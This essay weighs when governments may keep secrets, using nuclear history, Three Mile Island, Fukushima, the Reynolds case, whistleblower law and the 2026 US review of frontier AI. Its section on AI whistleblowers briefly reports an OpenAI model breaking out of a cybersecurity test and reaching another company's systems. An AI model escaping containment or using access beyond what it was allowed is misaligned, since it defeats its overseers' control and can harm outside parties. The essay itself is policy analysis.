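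Schoenfeld's best example of a harmful disclosure is a 1931 book by Herbert Yardley, a retired American codebreaker short of money, which revealed that the United States had read Japan's codes. He says the Japanese then improved their ciphers, and ten years later the Americans couldn't read military messages that might have warned them about Pearl Harbor. It's hard to know how much of this was due to Yardley, since Japan might have changed its codes anyway.

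Schoenfeld thinks that difficulty helps his case. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he believes nobody can measure the damage from a leak because enemies hide how they use the leaked information. He also believes even a small chance of harm is intolerable if the harm is grave enough, such as a hostile state getting a hydrogen bomb.

### A duty with a limit

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they think secrecy is right whenever it does more good than harm. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. A strict deontologist who believed in a duty to inform citizens would have had to announce the Manhattan Project in 1942, regardless of how Hitler used the news.

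Most people can't accept either position. Threshold deontology is a compromise, under which moral constraints hold until the harm of keeping them passes some level. A government would then have to tell citizens about a grave risk even if doing so meant losing a lawsuit, an election or some military convenience. It could stay silent only if disclosure risked a great enough disaster.

This is the best form of the argument from necessity because it explains why so many official excuses for secrecy fail. The Atomic Energy Commission's fear of being sued over the plutonium injections, for example, falls far short of the threshold.

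But officials have to measure how much the disclosure adds to the danger. Suppose a hydrogen bomb in the wrong hands would kill a million people. If publishing a design raises the chance of that by one in a thousand, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If publishing the fallout doses in a Utah town raises it by one in a billion, the expected toll from the same bomb is a thousandth of a death, and keeping a single child off contaminated milk could outweigh it. Schoenfeld is right that a small chance can be too much, but not every small chance can be, because almost any fact about a dangerous technology carries one.

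### Mokrosinska's reply

Mokrosinska defends some shallow secrets, but she denies that necessity can give a government the authority to keep them. She put her argument more briefly in March 2026, in the Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A democratic government gets its authority from moral principles, including accountability and the equal standing of citizens, and the same principles limit what it may do.
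2. To have authority to break one of these principles in an emergency, it would need a further principle saying when it may do so.
3. A threshold looks like such a principle. But nobody can foresee every threat, so when a new one appears somebody has to decide whether it counts. In practice the state decides.
4. The state may conclude that it needs a lower threshold to deal with the new threat, and a still lower one for the next, until the original principle no longer restrains it.
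5. A limit that officials can always move gives them no authority, so necessity can't either.

She builds on what the legal philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon have written about torture. They ask why consequences should start to determine right and wrong merely because they have become large. They also worry that an interrogator whose written rules permit torture in extreme cases will consider it in cases where it should never have come to mind.

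Mokrosinska thinks the law has the same problem. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet imagines listing every emergency in which a government may suspend the law, then facing one that isn't on the list. The government can call this emergency pressing enough to suspend the list as well.

She also cites real cases. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government used its emergency powers to put climate activists under house arrest during a United Nations summit. British ministers used a veto meant for "exceptional circumstances" to block the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner pointed out that the most important minutes would always seem exceptional.

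Mokrosinska doesn't conclude that a state must let a disaster happen. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. Officials justify an act with reasons they could have given beforehand, whereas an act is vindicated if the community afterwards has, all things considered, no reason to regret it. A vindicated act was still wrong, but people are glad that somebody did it. On this view, officials who keep a necessary secret exceed their authority and can only hope for vindication.

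She leaves open who would deliver that verdict. Prosecutors could decline to bring charges, or the public could judge the officials once the facts came out. Both would need the facts, and *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment* argues that secrecy is legitimate only if the people whose rights it affects can assess it later. Secrecy systems help a little with such assessment. In a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin observes that they preserve documents that someone might otherwise have shredded.

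Whether secrecy looks justified afterwards also depends heavily on luck. The planners of the Green Run were lucky that it did so little harm. A cautious official who had good reasons for keeping a secret would look worse than they did if it ended badly.

### Does the threshold have to slide?

In both of Mokrosinska's cases, the government decided whether its own situation was exceptional. Self-defence law also allows an exception, letting people kill when they must to save a life, and no legislature has ever listed all the threats that count. Yet new weapons haven't weakened the ban on killing, largely because a jury, rather than the killer, decides whether the danger was real. This suggests that thresholds loosen because of who applies them, which is a fault of institutions more than of the theory.

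Unforeseen threats are also a bigger problem for lists than for thresholds. For example, a threshold rule might let officials withhold a warning only if giving it would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. That would cover a technology nobody had thought of when the rule was written. Tushnet could answer that a government might claim it had to suspend this rule too, but a government could claim that about any law, including one with no emergency exception.

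Mokrosinska's argument about evidence is stronger. A jury hears the facts, but officials who keep a secret hold most of the facts about it, and judges tend to defer to them. Officials can lower the threshold without admitting it, by exaggerating the harm they predict. Honest officials will probably err in the same direction, because a disclosure that leads to disaster can end a career and an unnecessary secret rarely does. Harel and Sharon's question is also still a good one. A threshold deontologist can say that the duty to inform has great but limited weight, but then the duty starts to look like one more consideration for a consequentialist to weigh.

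A threshold fixed in advance by law might hold better if it were carefully worded. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) publicized an article on presidential secrecy in which three lawyers set the test as significant harm to the nation as a whole, excluding harm to the "political prospects of the incumbent officials". But American classification rules already forbid secrecy to avoid embarrassment, so careful wording alone won't be enough. *Too Many Secrets* proposes using the tests of the just war tradition: whether the cause is serious, whether war is a last resort, and whether it is in proportion to the threat. A last-resort test for secrecy would require officials to show that a partial warning wouldn't have been enough.

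Disclosure laws seem to work best when they name the information officials must publish. A 1957 law, passed after the Fermi reactor dispute, stopped the Atomic Energy Commission from withholding its safety panel's reports just because they were awkward. But the law didn't cover the update of WASH-740, the commission's study of reactor accidents, and the commission withheld it eight years later.

### The bomb before and after August 1945

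If any threat justifies secrecy, a German atomic bomb does. German scientists had discovered fission, and in 1942 nobody in Washington knew how far they had got toward a bomb. Announcing the Manhattan Project would have shown Hitler that the Americans thought a bomb could work. Mokrosinska would still say the project lacked democratic authority because it was a deep secret, but she could accept that it was vindicated.

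The secrecy continued after the threat changed. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered the following May. Japan had no serious prospect of building one. Officials now had different reasons for secrecy, such as surprising Japan and staying ahead of the Soviet Union. A review in Science for the People describes American nuclear secrecy as growing gradually from that first step against Germany. According to RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-11*, a discussion of Wellerstein's book, even the end of the Cold War made no sharp break.

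This is a fair example of the slide Mokrosinska describes. It also fits the institutional explanation, since nobody outside the project had to reapprove its secrecy once the German danger had passed.

Hudson Institute's *American Declassified*, a book review generally sympathetic to official secrecy, accepts that strict secrecy also slowed the project and may have prolonged the war.

Even at its strongest, the argument justified less secrecy than officials practised. When the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up and that gas shells in it might make it necessary to evacuate a few civilians. The Army could have used the same story to warn ranchers to stay indoors or leave, without revealing the bomb. It had soldiers ready to evacuate people but did not move anyone.

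By the end of August, the bomb was public knowledge and Japan had surrendered. Groves still denied or played down the radiation deaths, including under questioning in the Senate that November. Knowing how many people had died of radiation sickness would not have helped an enemy build a bomb. Groves's best defence would have been that public revulsion might force the United States to give up a weapon it would soon need against the Soviet Union. But that harm could only have happened if voters and allies changed their minds about the bomb. If it counts as a catastrophe that justifies secrecy, officials are entitled to hide the facts whenever they expect to lose a public argument.

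The denials also fail the vindication test, since it's hard to find anything good that came of them. The threshold has the practical advantage that an official could have used it in August 1945 to see that the case for secrecy had changed, whereas he couldn't have applied the vindication test until years later.

### Would the public panic?

Officials also argue that secrecy can be justified even without an enemy, because people who heard the truth would panic and hurt themselves or each other. If so, a government might be right to withhold a warning from the people in danger.

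Sociologists have studied panic since the 1950s, and they mostly disagree with the officials. Clarke's *Panic* (2002) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people in disasters are often terrified but seldom lose control. They tend to help those next to them, including strangers. The American survey of wartime bombing found little chaos even in burned cities, apart from some uncontrolled flight in Tokyo. E. L. Quarantelli, who helped found the main American centre for disaster research, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic.

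People may even be too calm in an emergency. In 1977 a fire at a supper club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Many customers filed quietly towards the exits, and some began to scream and push only when smoke and fire reached them. Clarke thinks more would have lived if they had felt some urgency earlier.

This evidence has limits. Clarke admits that nobody has done a full survey of disasters and that real stampedes happen. His later paper, *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (Clarke 2003), calls panic rare "at least in the United States". Much of the research concerns fires, floods and earthquakes, which people can see, but they can't see radiation or tell when they have gone far enough to be safe from it.

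Some researchers worry more about the people in charge than about the public. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) draw partly on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States to describe how powerful people fear panic in others, cause it, and panic themselves. Other writers took up the phrase "elite panic". The idea is useful, but the paper gives examples without measuring how often this happens, and Clarke and Chess describe their argument in the abstract as "evocative, not definitive".

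### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, is the best American evidence on the other side. Part of a reactor core melted on Wednesday 28 March 1979. On Friday, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. The advice to leave applied to a few thousand people at most. Time's *Atomic-age pioneers start their lives again* puts the number who left at about 100,000, and Dickinson College's *Saturday March 30 Day 3* puts it at up to 140,000.

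ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, calls these people "panic-stricken" and says the radiation had a negligible effect on health. Thornburgh had considered ordering a general evacuation but, according to TribLive, decided against it partly because he thought even a planned one could cause panic and deaths.

So a limited warning can lead many more people to leave than officials want, and this one disrupted a great many lives. But most of these people drove somewhere else to stay, which is not a stampede. They also had reasons to leave. On Thursday Thornburgh had said there was "no cause for alarm", expressly including pregnant women and small children, according to Dickinson College. A day later he told them to go. Meyer reports that Thornburgh had been getting conflicting information all that morning. Clarke says the company that ran the plant had played down the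 accident to "ease the level of panic and concern". A parent who had heard all this might sensibly decide to leave without waiting to learn more.

Over-evacuation is still dangerous, because it could block the roads for people who need to get out, and sick people may not survive the journey. These are reasons to tell people clearly who should go and who is safe at home.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The government had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where radioactive material would drift. It normally used data from the reactors, but the link had failed, so its operators assumed a tiny constant release and ran the system every hour. The results showed which way the plume would go, but not how large a dose anyone would get.

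The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* reports an official inquiry's finding that none of the agencies receiving these forecasts used them to plan evacuations or considered publishing them, because the forecasts didn't show actual doses. On the afternoon of 15 March, the forecasts showed the plume moving inland, towards the west and north-west. People from the city of Minamisoma and the town of Namie were leaving in much the same direction, and those who set out at about three o'clock probably travelled with the plume. That evening a monitoring car in Namie measured 330 microsieverts an hour, enough to give anyone standing outside a normal year's natural radiation in less than ten hours.

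*Japan Held Nuclear Data, Leaving Evacuees in Peril* (Onishi and Fackler, 2011) describes evacuees at Tsushima, a district of Namie, preparing rice with water from a mountain stream while the wind blew straight at them. Town officials learned about the forecasts two months later.

Goshi Hosono, who became the minister in charge of the crisis, said the government had withheld the data for fear of "creating a panic", according to Seenthis' *Anger in Japan Over Withheld Radiation Forecasts*. He also said the data were incomplete and inaccurate (Bellona, 2011). Toshiso Kosako, who had advised the prime minister, thought the prime minister's office didn't want the blame for costly evacuations if the estimates proved wrong.

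The records don't settle whether the leaders of Japan's science ministry decided to withhold the fallout forecasts, or why. The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) quotes an internal document saying that they decided on 15 March that the forecasts "could by no means be released to the public". They were looking at a simulation that assumed the reactors had released everything at once, which hadn't happened. But the inquiry found that they made no firm decision that day. It also withdrew a statement in its interim report that someone at the meeting had warned of "unnecessary confusion", because others present effectively denied it.

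The panic argument became more explicit later. When Haruki Madarame, the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, released a first estimate on 23 March, he said he had hesitated because it would cause "social turmoil", according to a newspaper report quoted in the Marxists Internet Archive's *What Did They Know...?*. In April the agencies planned to withhold some of the simulations because people would find them confusing. The government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, overruled them on 25 April and ordered the release of everything, and the country did not fall into turmoil.

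The delay may have done little lasting damage. Thyroid checks on children in three municipalities in late March found nobody above the screening level. But officials couldn't have known that on 15 March, and they could have given a simple warning that the wind was blowing north-west and people should go another way. Dozens of elderly patients died during or soon after hurried moves out of hospitals and nursing homes, which shows that officials had good reason both to avoid careless evacuations and to use the forecasts.

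The government had a better case for withholding its worst-case scenario. On 25 March Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, gave Prime Minister Naoto Kan a 15-page paper on what might happen if the plant went completely out of control. Evacuations might have had to extend up to 250 kilometres and include Tokyo. The Korea Times' *Japan kept silent on worst nuclear crisis scenario* (2012) reported that officials kept the paper secret because they feared widespread panic. Kondo later called the scenario "total fiction" in The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), and the Daily Herald reported him saying there would have been a week or two to widen the evacuation zone. If tens of millions of people had tried to leave Tokyo over something so unlikely, the result could have been disastrous, and disaster research offers little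 guidance on a case of that size.

This could justify a few weeks of silence, with someone ready to give the warning if the plant got worse. It doesn't explain why the paper stayed secret until the press got hold of it the following January. *Fukushima Crisis Concealed* (Quintana, 2012) notes that a task force handling the crisis kept no records of its meetings, which also makes it hard to judge the officials now. While the paper was still secret, Japan had begun to argue about whether to keep its other reactors. According to The Independent's *Revealed*, the thought of an uninhabitable Tokyo had turned Kan against nuclear power. He was trying to persuade voters who didn't have access to the paper he had read.

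## Officials, judges and insiders who check secrets for the public

In delegated oversight, people outside the agency that keeps a secret examine it on behalf of a public that isn't allowed to see it. For example, a committee of Japan's parliament could have read the worst-case paper that had alarmed the prime minister on behalf of voters, who couldn't see it. Overseers need access to the secret and some power to act on what they find. They also need a reason to object, which access alone doesn't give them.

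### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 Act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, the committee could send its own bills to both chambers.

The committee sometimes used this access well. It held the 1957 fallout hearings, and in 1959 its chairman released the secret letters about stratospheric debris. But many members were enthusiasts who thought the Commission was moving too slowly. In 1949 Senator McMahon pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1956 the committee's Democrats tried to make the government build power reactors itself. The Price-Anderson Act, which insured the nuclear industry, was named after two committee members. In 1965 Chet Holifield, by then the committee's chairman, approved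 the two-page letter that replaced the unpublished accident study.

The committee therefore knew about the accident study and helped to keep it quiet. Party rivalry may explain part of the difference. In 1957 and 1959 Democrats ran the committee and a Republican president appointed the commissioners, whereas in 1965 Democrats held both the committee and the presidency. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, by which time critics saw it as too close to the industry.

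### Advisers and inspectors

Advisory boards can be more independent, but officials don't have to follow their advice. In October 1949 the Commission's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced". They also wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy.

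Two days later Edwin Johnson, a senator on the Joint Committee, mentioned the bomb on television while arguing for tighter secrecy. So Americans learned by accident that their government was considering the bomb, but not that its scientific advisers opposed it. Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, and the advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s.

An adviser on secret matters also needs a clearance, which the agency can take away. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's in 1954. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the final decision was based on his character and associations. The case gave other advisers a reason to be careful.

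Inspectors check whether people follow the rules. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber without realizing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. The public heard about it because officers told a military newspaper. Later inquiries found that the Air Force had neglected its nuclear work for years and that routine inspections hadn't corrected the problem.

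Until 2017 the Pentagon disclosed whether nuclear units had passed or failed their inspections. It then made even the grades secret, so that enemies couldn't learn of weaknesses. A thief could use a detailed list of faults but would learn very little from a bare "fail", which lets voters and members of Congress ask what went wrong.

Oversight of civilian nuclear plants is a better model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each plant and publishes most of their safety findings, while withholding details about security. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) draws partly on this arrangement in proposing to place independent examiners inside AI companies. Such examiners would help the public much less if the government classified their conclusions.

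### The crash report in Reynolds

Judges may choose to see very little of the secret material, as the leading American case shows, even though they look like ideal overseers because they don't run weapons programmes and are hard to dismiss.

On 6 October 1948 an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, so he treated negligence as established and ruled for the widows.

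The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) reversed that ruling and set out how the government can claim a privilege for military secrets:

1. The head of the department must personally consider the material and make a formal claim.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.
3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe. But if military secrets really are at stake, no need is great enough to overcome the privilege.
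4. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge shouldn't insist on reading the document, even in private.

The Court warned that judges must not abandon control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". It then accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. The justices reasoned that a report on a plane testing secret equipment would probably mention the equipment. They also thought the widows should have accepted an offer to question the three surviving crew members. Questioning the crew was a real alternative, though they might not have known what investigators had learned about the plane's maintenance. The widows settled for 75 percent of their original award.

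In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the engineers, discovered online that the Air Force had declassified old accident reports, and she ordered this one. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without describing it. They mostly described negligence, which was attributed to the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. The Air Force had also not fitted heat shields that its own instructions required to prevent engine fires.

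The surviving widow and the families of the other two went back to court for the remaining 25 percent. They alleged, as the Utah sheep ranchers had, that the Air Force had committed fraud on the court. In 2003 the Supreme Court refused to reopen its decision, so they started again in a lower court and lost there too.

In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit based its decision largely on the meaning of the word "its". The Air Force secretary had objected to disclosing the plane's mission or information about "its operation or performance". The families said that "its" meant the secret equipment, about which the report revealed almost nothing. The court found both readings conceivable but thought it more logical that "its" meant the bomber, which the report did discuss. The widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. The court concluded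 that the secretary's statement could be read as truthful, so there was no fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

The court pointed out that the report named the squadron running the project and said that the mission needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. It added that nobody could now be sure what would have interested a Soviet spy. This is the mosaic argument again, and it's a fair point, but the government could easily have removed those details and left the findings about maintenance.

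According to the Federation of American Scientists' description of his book, the legal scholar Louis Fisher thinks the Supreme Court would have done better to read the report in private or let the widows keep their award. Letting them keep the award would have protected the secret completely, since the Air Force would have paid them without releasing its report. The government faces a similar choice in criminal trials, where it may have to drop a prosecution if it won't reveal evidence the defendant needs. The justices refused to apply that rule to people suing the government.

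*Reynolds* also shows the weakness of relying on time limits. The report came out after about half a century. The delay had made it safe to release, but by then two of the three widows were dead and the ruling was so old that it was almost impossible to undo. The appeals court called the presumption against reopening such an old judgment "a steep cliff-face to scale".

### Sagar's dilemma

In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar (2013) argues that problems like these are built into delegated oversight. Lawmakers and judges usually depend on the executive for information about its secrets, and they lack the expertise to judge how much harm a disclosure would do. Giving a small group of overseers full access would solve that problem, but Sagar objects that "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books), so citizens would have to trust them as blindly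 as they had trusted the officials.

The remaining option is unauthorized disclosure, which doesn't depend on the executive's cooperation and lets the public examine the evidence for itself. Sagar doesn't think leaks solve the problem either. A leaker breaks the law on one person's judgement, may not know what harm will follow, and may be trying to win an internal argument. Readers can't judge the motives of a leaker who stays anonymous. Senior officials also leak selectively to make their own policies look good. Appleby (2014), in *Grey zone*, describes the difficulty as protecting whistleblowers without creating an "accountability vacuum".

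The nuclear record supports much of this, but Sagar is probably too pessimistic about lawmakers. Senator Anderson depended on the executive branch for the letters he released in 1959, but he got them because the Defense Department and the Commission disagreed. Overseers can do well when agencies compete to persuade them. Judges often have more power than they use, as the trial judge in *Reynolds* showed.

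Another reply, from Chinen, is that overseers can press officials on why a secret needs protection without knowing the secret itself. If the answers are poor, they can give the argument for secrecy much less weight. This works best when the consequences are grave, as in a decision to go to war.

The public can also watch the overseers to some extent. A committee could publish how often it objected to a secret and how often officials gave way, without revealing the secrets themselves. Those figures wouldn't prove that the committee had done its job, but if it had objected to nothing in ten years, the public would have reason to ask why.

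### When a leak is justified

Sagar would keep leaking illegal, because no single official can be certain which disclosures serve the public. But he accepts that an official may sometimes be right to break the law. Jack Shafer's review of his book, quoted in *When are leaks legitimate?*, gives five conditions:

- The disclosure reveals real wrongdoing or abuse of authority.
- The leaker has solid evidence and isn't relying on hearsay.
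- The harm to public safety isn't out of proportion to the benefit.
- The leaker reveals as little as possible.
- The leaker does so openly, so that others can judge the motive.

Mordechai Vanunu's case tests these conditions. Vanunu was a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona, and in 1986 he gave photographs and a detailed account of it to the *Sunday Times*. Experts concluded from them that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome before the story appeared, and he served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

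Vanunu gave his name and had excellent evidence, but he also described how the plant produced its materials, which voters didn't need to know. Sagar's condition about wrongdoing is the hardest to apply to him. Israel had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building the weapons didn't break it, and Israeli leaders had made the decision in their official capacity. Vanunu was probably wrong to speak under Sagar's conditions, unless deciding something so important without telling the public counts as an abuse of authority. Sagar's conditions work well for crimes, but less well for grave risks that officials impose lawfully.

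The Tshwane Principles, a non-binding document from June 2013, list disclosures that deserve protection. These cover crimes and corruption, as well as dangers to public health, safety and the environment. The motive of the person making the disclosure doesn't matter as long as they reasonably believe the information is true. Twenty-two organizations and academic centres drafted the principles after consulting more than 500 experts, and finished the work in Tshwane, South Africa.

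Under the principles, insiders should normally go first to someone inside the agency or to an independent oversight body. They may go to the public if that body fails to act, if they reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if people face a serious and imminent danger. They must disclose only what is reasonably necessary and reasonably believe that the public interest in knowing outweighs the harm. Insiders who don't meet these conditions should still be able to argue in court that the disclosure did more good than harm.

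American law gives leakers no such defence. When the government tried Daniel Ellsberg over the Pentagon Papers, the judge stopped him from telling the jury why he had copied them. The judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, before the jury reached a verdict. The Tshwane approach carries a risk, since a sincere and reasonable leaker can still be disastrously mistaken. But it lets a court examine that mistake afterwards, whereas a rule that ignores the leaker's reasons treats someone who exposed a danger much like someone who sold a bomb design.

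### Reporting dangers from AI

Like Vanunu, people who work on advanced AI are often in a weak position because the danger they want to report may be legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They say it's unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector workers, and most protections cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

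U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager. An employer who retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages. Employers couldn't use contracts to take these rights away.

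Congress hasn't passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senate Judiciary Committee publicity cites support from 22 groups, but PolicySoup's page tracking the bill lists it as still in committee. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By 18 September, the Senate had failed to bring its version of the defence bill to the floor, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. Negotiators from the two chambers could still add the amendment, but the most obvious chance for a vote on it had passed.

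Other bills cover parts of the problem. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that in May the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors from retaliation ordered by a federal employee. This could matter to AI companies that work for the government. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a House bill in October to protect whistleblowers who work at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction.

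California already has a law, SB 53, but it protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is protected. The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might have no protection. New York's general employment law is broader in one respect, because it covers warnings about substantial dangers to public health or safety even when nobody has broken the law.

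None of these protections clearly covers disclosing classified information. Grassley's bill doesn't mention classification and protects only a "lawful act", which usually excludes giving a classified finding to someone without clearance. States can't authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. Federal employees may take classified evidence to an inspector general, and a 1998 law gives intelligence staff and contractors a route to the congressional intelligence committees. But an engineer at an AI company that submits its models for government review may not belong to either group.

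This gap matters more now that the government classifies its tests of advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that it's unclear even who may see the rules of the review. Suppose an engineer learned from a classified test that a model was dangerous and thought officials were ignoring the result. The safest people to tell would be officials who had already seen that result. If the engineer told the public, prosecutors could bring charges, and the jury might never hear why the engineer spoke out.

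## What governments disclose and withhold about frontier AI

The American review of advanced AI models is based on a public presidential order, a classified test, and rules that officials have shown to companies but not to the public. It is unclear whether the rules are classified. A White House official called them unclassified in August 2026, but in October the government treated them as a national security secret.

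### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published the full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), three days later. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a test for AI models and a framework for reviewing models that exceed the test's threshold.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, such as how well they can break into computer networks. A model that scores above a certain threshold counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects secret government networks, sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and so in effect decides which models the review covers. Agencies may share their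 assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for telling anyone else.

The test concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being very good at helping people make biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this focus as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards security.

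The framework is voluntary, and the order disclaims any compulsory licensing of AI models. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so they can use it to strengthen their defences. The public may have to wait longer. The order describes the test as classified, but doesn't use that word for the framework.

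The Congressional Research Service noted that the order never defines a covered frontier model. It warned that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the problems. It added that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

### The halt to published evaluations

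The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already tested advanced models. In late 2024, when it had a different name, the office and its British counterpart had published joint test results for two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The office published them by choice, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements that gave it early access to models did not provide for public transparency.

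A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the office. Several unnamed people familiar with the matter said the administration had told the office to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026).

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help every later researcher. He also cited CAISI's finding of serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, information that American businesses could use to avoid them. Budd welcomed the NSA's involvement and accepted that some findings might have to stay secret, but he asked the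 administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

CAISI soon published more assessments, but of Chinese models. On 8 July it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model that had come out three weeks earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) at the time of its release. It found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released in February. Making that comparison required CAISI to disclose roughly how capable the American model was too, though that model was no longer new by July.

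Later that month, the UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's weights were due for release by 27 July. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released in August. It also lists guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft, open for public comment until February 2027, on how to evaluate the extra ability that AI gives its users.

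In November a wire story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the office had no permanent leader, that it had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. The claim about publishing is too sweeping, given the office's assessments of Chinese models. The halt seems to apply mainly to American models, which are the most capable and the ones most Americans use.

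CAISI has ordinary reasons to treat the two groups differently. American companies share unreleased models with it in confidence and might stop if it published unflattering results. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so keeping an assessment of one secret protects little. But the American government also has an interest in publicizing the faults of Chinese products, and readers of CAISI's reports can't compare those faults with whatever it has found in American models since June.

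### Two models taken offline

On 12 June, ten days after the order took effect, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent a directive to Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Within ninety minutes Anthropic had suspended worldwide access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that later sued to obtain the rules of the AI review, states in its *Complaint* (2026) that nobody had ever used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

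The suspension was never a deep secret, because Anthropic's customers could see immediately that the models were gone. The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted partners, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. When Protect Democracy sued in September, the public still didn't know who those partners were or how officials had chosen them. Protect Democracy also believes, but has no documents to prove, that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

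These events make "voluntary" harder to interpret. A company that saw the government take a competitor's best products offline in an afternoon might well agree to a review it could legally refuse.

### A framework shown only to companies

On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order had called for. It collects reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair. A short press release described its purpose but did not identify the participating companies, the terms they had accepted or the law that authorized the clearinghouse.

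On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the review framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The official reportedly said that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

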